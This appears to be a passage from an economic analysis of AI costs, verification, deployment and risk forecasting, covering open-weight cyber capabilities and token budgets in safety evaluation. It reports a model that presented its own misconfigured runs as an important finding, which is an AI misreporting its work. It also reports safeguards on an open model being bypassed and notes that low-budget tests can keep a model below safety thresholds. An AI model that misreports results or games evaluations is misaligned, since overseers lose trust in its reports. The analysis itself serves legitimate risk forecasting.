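The formula also leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. Erol and colleagues demonstrate this by having Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer GPQA Diamond questions at random. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine attempt. One guess in four is right and each guess costs almost nothing, but a buyer who could tell which guess was right would have little need for the model.

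If checking each answer costs even a dollar, the ranking reverses. The guesser then costs about $4 per correct answer. OpenAI's o1, which cost 25 cents per attempt and was right 74% of the time, comes to (0.25 + 1)/0.74 = $1.69 per correct answer, if we treat all the questions as equally hard.

### Adding the cost of checking

If each attempt costs *c* and each check costs *v*, both are paid 1/p times on average, so:

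cost of an accepted result = (c + v)/p

The table uses a checking cost of $5.

| Attempt cost | Success rate | Cost of an accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | $30 |
| $10 | 90% | $16.67 |
| $1 | 50% | $12 |
| $0.10 | 50% | $10.20 |
| $1 | 90% | $6.67 |

Cutting the cost of an attempt tenfold saves the buyer $18, and cutting it tenfold again saves $1.80. Once an attempt costs $1, raising the success rate to 90% saves $5.33, more than the buyer would save if the model were free.

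Making attempts free would divide the total by 1 + c/v, and making them perfectly reliable would divide it by 1/p. Those factors are 3 and 2 at the start, and 1.2 and 2 after the first price drop. There is therefore more to gain from cheaper models until checking makes up most of the cost, and more to gain from accuracy after that.

Firms rarely retry indefinitely. More realistically, a firm tries the model once, checks the result, and pays a person W if it fails. The average cost is then c + v + (1 − p)W, which is less than W exactly when (c + v)/p < W. This is the same condition for using the model as before, but it no longer depends on retries being independent. The saving is smaller, however. If the person charges $40, the average cost for the first row of the table is $30 with unlimited independent retries and $35 with one attempt.

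### How much checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, using tasks that took experts an average of seven hours. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that GPT-5's speed-up drops to between 1.12 and 1.39 times when an expert reviews the output and redoes whatever fails. Review time alone limits the speed-up to 3.6 times.

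That limit means reviewing took at least 28% (1/3.6) of the time needed to do the work. If half the drafts pass, letting the model try once and having a human fix the failures takes 0.28 + 0.50 = 78% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.3 times even if the model is free and instant. If 90% pass, the speed-up is 2.6 times. A cheaper version of GPT-5, now an old model, would have saved these experts almost nothing.

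Reviewers can also check less as models improve. Lijo treats checking as a search in which a worker needs an average of κ minutes to find an error that is present, so the chance of still missing it shrinks exponentially with time. The worker weighs this time against the cost of an error that gets through. With κ at 5 minutes, 10 minutes to repair an error found in time, and 600 minutes to deal with one found later, checking stops being worthwhile once the model's error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that threshold:

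best checking time = κ × ln(error rate/threshold)

An AI model that is wrong 10% of the time warrants about 12 minutes of checking, and one that is wrong 1% of the time warrants less than a minute. Under these assumptions, improvements above the threshold save time but don't reduce the errors that reach the customer, because the worker checks a better model's work less. The share of results with an undetected error stays at 0.85% until the worker stops checking.

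A firm also has to verify that its model has crossed the threshold. Doing so with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts without an error, all on the same kind of task. At $5 per audit, this costs $1,760.

Firms that stop checking too early get faster but worse results. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer compared drafts with company filings, with nine figures to check in each draft. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when the instructions were accurate. The experiment used a single AI model, so it is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

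### When a task becomes cheaper than a person

Some tasks are too expensive when AI first manages them. Let C be the cost of an acceptable result at that point, W the human price, and g the yearly fall in log cost. After t years the cost is Ce^(−gt). Setting this equal to W gives the crossing date:

t = ln(C/W)/g

Epoch AI's example is an AI system that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If a person would do it for $2,000, the AI system's cost has to fall by a factor of 25 to match that, and ln 25 = 3.22. The first three rates below are estimates of the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score, and the last is Zhu's market-wide rate for token prices.

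| Yearly fall in cost | Log rate g | Wait without checking | Wait with checking and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.61 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 13 times | 2.56 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.7 times | 0.51 | 6.3 years | 9.0 years |

The last column assumes that an attempt initially costs $50,000, that half the attempts succeed, and that each check costs $500. Using the model then saves money when an attempt costs less than pW − v = 0.5 × $2,000 − $500 = $500. The attempt cost has to fall by a factor of 100 instead of 25, so the wait is ln(C/(pW − v))/g. If a check costs $1,000 or more, using the model never saves money at this success rate, however cheap attempts become.

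The choice of rate matters far more than the exact human price. Doubling W brings the crossing forward by ln 2/g, which is less than four months if AI prices fall tenfold a year. The same formula gives the delay if a chip shortage doubles sellers' markups. Wage differences between countries can shift the crossing more. Erol and colleagues estimate that paying an expert to solve an AIME problem costs up to $20 at US rates and $4.55 at Indian rates. At the same tenfold yearly fall, an AI system that was initially too expensive in both countries would undercut the American expert about eight months earlier than the Indian one.

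A constant rate also underestimates how quickly the cost of a newly reached score falls if costs fall fastest at the beginning. On the path based on Roodman and Bye's figures, where the decline slows evenly over two years, the cost of the $50,000 task falls to $2,000 in about ten months. However, those figures come from questions and games that models can finish quickly, and nobody has measured the same decline for a job this large.

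OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI-1 show that a forecast can greatly underestimate how fast costs fall. The o3 preview cost $4,560 per puzzle. If that cost had fallen 13-fold a year, it would not have reached the human price of $5 until the summer of 2027, but by July 2026 a better score already cost two cents per puzzle. Forecasters who start from the cost of a record score should check how much of that cost went toward only the last few points.

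### Measured costs of agents and people

AI is already far cheaper than people on many office tasks, not counting the cost of checking its work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both the people and the agents completed, the agents took 88% less time.

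These savings don't include the cost of poor work. At $2.39 per attempt and with free checking, an agent would save money if it succeeded more than 10% of the time. If each check cost $10, the agent would have to succeed more than 50% of the time, or more than 40% if the agent itself were free. A further fall in the agent's price would therefore change the decision only for tasks where its success rate is between 40% and 50%.

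*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) measures accuracy and cost on 690 workplace tasks. The best agent completed 43% of them in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. Qwen3.5, a recent model, exceeds GPT-4's 2024 performance at about a hundredth of the cost. The table compares the most accurate model with the cheapest one listed, and its last two columns apply the checking formula.

| Model | Tasks completed | Harmful side effects | Cost per task | Accepted result, $1 check | Accepted result, $5 check |
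|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | $1.39 | $5.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 | $1.16 | $5.71 |

Kimi costs one-sixteenth as much per attempt, but it is the better buy only if a check costs less than about $3, or a few minutes of someone's time at typical wages.

Harmful actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person, make the cheap model less attractive. Fable costs 33 cents more per task and causes 4.9 fewer harmful actions per 100 tasks, so avoiding each one costs about $6.80. For a firm that doesn't check every action, Fable is worth the extra money if the average harmful action costs more than that to fix, even before counting the additional tasks Fable completes.

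### What happens to demand as prices fall

Users have responded to better and cheaper models partly by giving them more to do. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used an average of 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell. The price per token would have had to fall 65% in those seven months to keep the cost per request constant.

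It is unclear how much of this increase the lower price caused. The paper's estimates of the effect are positive or negative depending on the statistical method, so a lower price could lead developers to use more or fewer tokens per request. The paper also finds that people send more complex work to more capable models. A firm's spending on AI can therefore grow quickly even while every job it was already doing gets cheaper, so total spending is a poor test of a crossing forecast.

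*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This shows that customers don't simply choose the cheapest model. But the study compares different models, and the expensive ones are generally better, so it doesn't measure how much more customers would use the model they already prefer if it became cheaper. We therefore can't extrapolate from it to conclude that a 13-fold fall in price would raise use by less than 20%.

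The same study found that cost-sensitive users do much of their work with open models, while customers stay with expensive models where mistakes have serious consequences. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese AI companies, many of which release open-weight models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how much people use these companies' models, because the models are cheap and other companies can host the open-weight ones without paying the developer. At the relative costs of Kimi and Fable on WorkBench, a tenth of the revenue would pay for 1.6 times as many tasks.

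### Enough chips for hundreds of millions of agents

Chip supply could limit deployment even when AI is cheaper than people. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. Memory is the scarcest component, so they use projected memory shipments to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

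The result is 30 to 170 million agents using the strongest models. Because they can run day and night, they would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The comparison with employees is based only on hours, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

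Li and Bye also calculate that the agents would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of their computation served paying customers at current prices. Leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. The difference could mean that revenue is about to grow even faster, or that companies are building more capacity than customers will want.

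A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that prices fall by about half every quarter, so current prices are a bad basis for the estimate. The objection is only partly right, because when an agent gets cheaper by needing less computation, the same chips can run more agents, and revenue per chip doesn't have to fall. Revenue per chip does fall if computation gets cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. In either case, customers have to find work for many more agents.

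There is little sign so far of a glut in computing capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6× while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. A shortage now could still be followed by a glut in 2027, especially if much of the current demand comes from a few kinds of work, such as programming.

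### Does price or quality limit use?

There is a strong case that quality is now the main limit on deployment. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their own office and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person would have had to revise or reject every result.

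Some of the mistakes would be expensive to find. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusion could easily have accepted it. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the standard. If none of a model's results are acceptable, p is zero and the model isn't worth using at any price.

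But some tasks are close to the threshold even when the average is 65%, and use can change quickly once a model crosses it. Hong and colleagues removed the task of producing a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Price still matters for low-value tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. For these tasks, the event to forecast is the release of a cheaper model with the same accuracy, and the crossing formula applies directly. The formula can't be applied to open-ended research or design until some model produces acceptable work, because until then there is no starting cost.

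Models can take as long to become reliable at a task as to become affordable. METR's time-horizon curve gives a rough estimate of how long reliability takes. If the curve's slope k is 1, a model's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 90% when its time horizon grows ninefold, which takes about 11 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. Reaching 99% takes about two years, and reaching 99.15%, where Lijo's worker could stop checking, takes slightly longer. By comparison, the $50,000 task would reach the human price in 17 months if its price fell tenfold each year.

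These waits can overlap, because the price of an attempt falls while models become more reliable. They can also lengthen if the reliable model is new and expensive. The 99% estimate is especially uncertain, since it extends the curve to a range where a few very hard or badly specified tasks could keep the success rate down for years. A firm can replace much of this guesswork by running current models on its own tasks and recording the success rate, the checking time and the cost of each attempt.

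## Forecasting risk

Forecasts of a dangerous capability should separate two dates. The first is when someone can obtain the capability at some price, which depends on the accuracy ceiling. The second is when an actor with a particular budget can afford it, which also depends on how fast the cost falls after the first date. Firms mostly care about the second date, but the first matters more for some risks because a government may pay far more than any wage for a single success.

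Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, found a weakness that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. HAWK is only a candidate for a US standard and no deployed system uses it, so the result put nobody's data at risk. But in mid-2026, an organisation with $100,000 and access to the model could afford research of this kind, while a hobbyist with $1,000 could not come close.

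### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, analyse the same two movements for the cost of training a model. If a developer spends *i* dollars on training, the model's performance is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips do. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves with training methods. As they improve, a given level of performance costs less. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect, and it corresponds to a fall in C(a, t), the cost at fixed accuracy. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given sum also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. It corresponds to a rise in A(c, t), the accuracy at fixed cost.

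Pilz and colleagues compare three kinds of actor: the companies that spend most on training, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. If a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold, better chips and methods help all three reach it, but the biggest spenders get there first, the moderate spenders later and the individuals last. By then the biggest spenders' models have improved further and may pose a second danger. Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in the largest developers' models and spread from there. They allow for exceptions among specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3, so a government that watched only the largest training runs would miss a dangerous model of that size.

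Most of this also applies to the cost of running models, because it requires only that accuracy rise with spending and that the accuracy achievable at a given cost improve over time. However, once a developer has trained a model and made it available, small actors need only enough money to run it, so a capability can spread long before they could afford to train such a model themselves.

The largest developers are also less certain to be the first to encounter a danger. A customer with enough money can spend more on running a public model than its developer spent on testing it, and may discover something the developer missed. Developers still have an advantage because they have access to their private models and can run models without paying a markup.

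### How long the interval lasts

Suppose a capability costs Bmax when someone first reaches it, where Bmax is the largest budget anyone will spend on it. If the log of the cost then falls by g a year, the crossing formula for deployment also gives the interval between the two dates, with a smaller budget B in place of the human price:

t = ln(Bmax/B)/g

The table shows the wait, in years, for a capability that initially costs $1 million. The last column assumes that the cost falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, slowing over two years to a factor of 4.7 a year.

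| Budget | 5 times a year | 13 times a year | 75 times a year | Fast, then slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $10,000 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| $1,000 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The column for 75 gives only a minimum for long waits, because costs fall that fast only when a score is new. On the slowing path, the actor with $1,000 waits as long as it would at a constant factor of 13, but the actor with $100,000 waits a third less than it would at that constant factor. The average rate is therefore most misleading for actors just below the top, such as smaller governments, which are probably more capable of serious harm than hobbyists.

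The formula overstates the wait if the first success cost less than the full budget, Bmax, in which case the actual cost should replace Bmax. It can also do so when the first success was wasteful, as o3's record on ARC-AGI-1 was. But these rates come from short questions and games, and the cost of a 60-hour research project may fall more slowly.

Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because finished work also needs retries, checks and a person's approval. This is a good objection to forecasts about firms, but it applies less to attackers, who don't need approval and can often see at once whether an attempt worked. The objection still holds where results are hard to check. For example, Claude took a week to find Anthropic's second cryptographic result, and two researchers then took nearly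 a month to gain confidence in it.

### Released weights remove a second barrier

Even if someone can afford to misuse a closed model, its developer can refuse their requests, monitor their use, ban their accounts or withdraw the model. The second date therefore comes only once the actor can afford the capability and a model with that capability is available without effective safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) removes most of the second barrier, the need for permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore roughly measures how long the need for permission protects anyone.

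On cyber tasks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that this lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from an attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but found its overall ability similar to that of a December 2025 model.

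AISI cautioned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. Open-weight models soon matched those jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic's model appeared, so the lag has roughly held while freely available models have become more capable.

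Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI later found an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The index usually rises 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Closed models had gained those 8 points in four months, so the lag looks short partly because they had just improved quickly.

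The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Contamination can inflate scores on public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to what open-weight models can do on unfamiliar work. But AISI's cyber tests are also private and show a short lag.

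Whether money or permission holds an actor back depends on the actor's budget. If an open-weight model takes six months to catch up, the cost falls in that time by a factor of 3.6 when costs fall 13-fold a year, and by a factor of 8.7 when they fall 75-fold. Actors who can pay at least roughly a quarter of the original cost in the first case, or a ninth in the second, are waiting mainly for the weights, while poorer actors are waiting for the price to fall. In the HAWK example, a group with $30,000 would be waiting for an open-weight model of the same ability. The hobbyist with $1,000 would wait about 1.8 years for the price to fall far enough at the 13-fold rate.

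That calculation treats release and price as separate, but releasing a cheap model can change both at once. AISI found that a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress there, so these figures don't compare cost at fixed accuracy. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, the cost per task fell from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a factor of 45 in five months. The cost of harder tasks may not have fallen as quickly.

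Individuals can already afford some serious cyberattacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, could produce a working attack on a recent Firefox release for about $1,000 of computation.

### What developers and governments can do in the meantime

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". During this period, a developer can test the model, inform governments and give defenders early access.

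Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open-weight models.

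The defenders' head start may have been longer than five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag with a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index for cyber tasks. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. Two models can both build complete attacks and still differ in how often they succeed and against which targets.

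Z.ai also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay allows some testing but adds little to a lag of several months. If costs fall by a factor of 13 a year, they fall by only about 9% in two weeks.

Governments can require developers to share what they find, and monitor the largest computing clusters. Pilz and colleagues also suggest controls on physical inputs, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would still work after a model's weights had spread because they don't depend on controlling the model. An agreement among developers to pause works only while few actors can reach the capability. The interval before actors with smaller budgets can reach it indicates which of these measures can be in place in time. If the cost falls by a factor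 of 13 each year, a law that takes two years to pass would come before an actor with a thousandth of the original budget could reach the capability, but more than a year after an actor with a tenth could.

Withholding weights also hurts defenders. With a downloadable model, they can work on private systems without sending data to the developer, and small organisations can use it without being invited to an early-access programme. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. The balance depends on the field. In software, defenders can use a strong model to find and help fix a flaw before attackers exploit it with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for something that a weaker model helped to design. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger in biology than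 in most of computer security.

### Which component each risk follows

Risks differ in how many successes they require and in who pays for the attempts.

| Risk | What to forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One severe event caused by a well-funded actor or a developer's own system | The ceiling | One success is enough, and the actor can pay the record cost |
| Fraud and routine cyberattack | Cost at fixed accuracy | Profit depends on many cheap attempts, often with old capabilities |
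| Large numbers of autonomous copies | Both | The system must be able to work unaided, and each copy must be cheap enough to multiply |

For a developer's own system, the relevant ceiling is that of its private models, which may be well above any published record. The third row needs both components because the ceiling determines whether a copy can operate without help, while cost determines how many copies can run. If a copy costs $100 an hour, $1 million keeps about 60 running for a week. After a 13-fold fall in cost, the same money runs about 770. The supply of chips also limits the number of copies. On Li and Bye's estimates, the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run between 11 and 63 times as many copies of a cheap model as of a leading one. A lower markup makes copies cheaper but doesn't increase the number those chips can run.

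One objection is that the chance of a severe event depends on how many actors can cause it, and therefore on cost. Suppose ten actors can afford a dangerous capability when it first appears, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, for a total of about 1% that year. If the cost falls by a factor of 13 a year and the number of able actors grows in proportion, there are 130 actors in the second year and 1,690 in the third, and the yearly chance rises to 12% and then 82%. These numbers are invented, and the risk would probably grow more slowly, because poorer actors often lack the staff, equipment or motive and because defences improve. But the objection is right that falling costs can determine when a severe event becomes probable, even though the ceiling determines when it first becomes possible.

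The opposite objection can be made to the second row, that even routine attackers need models near the ceiling. Once defenders have used a model to find and fix the flaws it can detect, an attacker with an equally good model finds few left. The attacker's success then depends on the gap between the two sides' models, which can stay the same while the cost of reaching every fixed score falls. This objection is convincing for well-defended targets, but many people and small organisations install updates late or never, and an old, cheap capability is still enough against them.

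Forecasting risk is also difficult because AI may be only a small part of the cost of a crime. If a fraud attempt costs $1 in computation and $20 in other expenses, making the AI free would reduce the total by less than 5%.

The available data on ordinary victims fit this last point better than they fit a simple price forecast. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos conducted in June and September 2026 and finds no detectable rise in the share of US adults affected. The cost of a fixed score falls by 47% in an average quarter. If cyber incidents had risen in inverse proportion to that cost, they would have increased by almost 90% between the two polls, which a national survey would probably detect.

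The polls are much weaker evidence about severe attacks or about what happened later. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only shortly before the September poll, and a survey of individuals can miss a rare attack on a company or a government. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents in October, many of them involving AI. Counts of newly discovered software flaws have also risen sharply, but Epoch AI cautions that part of the rise may come from more people looking for them. These counts reflect defenders' successes as well as attackers' opportunities.

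### Test budgets in safety evaluation

Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities before deciding what safeguards they need. A test with a small budget understates what a model can do with a larger one, and can make a danger look more distant than it is.

AISI and the security company Irregular measured the effect on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, the model would need them only under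 the larger limit.

The same gap can be expressed as a delay. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller. If costs fall by a factor of 13 each year, an actor who can afford only the smaller budget today could afford the 30% success rate in about 15 months (ln 25 / ln 13 ≈ 1.25 years). If they fall by a factor of 5, it would take two years. The low-budget test measures what a poor actor can do now, but it gives little information about what a rich actor can do now or what the poor one will be able to do later.

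Low token limits also distort trends. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50%. For the best models on cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend among leading models over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

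At the lower limit, horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a two-hour horizon takes 20 months to reach 40 hours, a working week. From 14 hours, reaching 40 takes seven months, or between four and five if the pace is 60% faster. A forecast based on the lower limit is therefore more than a year too late for an actor who can pay for 50 million tokens.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed the 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. So a model can fail a long task because it reached the tester's token limit.

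Larger budgets help on some tasks more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five outside cybersecurity, they set budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks, but levelled off within the usual budgets on a medical test. Letting models submit repeated answers helped on every benchmark where the study examined it, and telling them whether an answer was correct helped most on two. A tester therefore has to decide which kinds of feedback a real attacker would have. Someone attacking a computer system can often see that an attempt has failed, while someone following instructions for a biological experiment may learn that only after weeks of work, if at all.

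McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing old and new models at equal budgets. Scores at high budgets indicate what well-funded actors could do, and scores at low budgets indicate what is accessible to people with little money. In March 2026, AISI found that some organisations reported their token, time and cost limits but that the practice was inconsistent. Without those limits, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that was cut short. A safety framework that ties safeguards to a score also needs to specify the budget, since a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by spending less on the test.

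For short tasks, cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit. AISI's average run under the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. For work like the HAWK project, five attempts at each of 20 problems, at $100,000 an attempt, would cost $10 million. Testers will have to estimate some high-budget results from cheaper runs, and AISI is developing methods for this. Straight extrapolation could overestimate or underestimate those results, because a model may stop improving just beyond the tested range or may suddenly complete a task that it had nearly finished.

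A useful report would combine the score at each budget with a projected price. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time at $1 per attempt, 15% at $10 and 30% at $100. If a 30% success rate is the threshold for concern, an actor who can spend $100 per attempt has already reached it.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate now | Wait for 30% at 13 times a year | Wait for 30% at 5 times a year |
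|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | none | none |
| $10 | 15% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| $1 | 5% | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

These waits depend on someone releasing cheaper models of the same ability with no better safeguards, as Chinese developers did in 2026. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test as prices fall and tighten its safeguards when necessary. A developer can decide only once whether to publish a model's weights, so it should judge the model by what people will be able to afford to do with it several years later.
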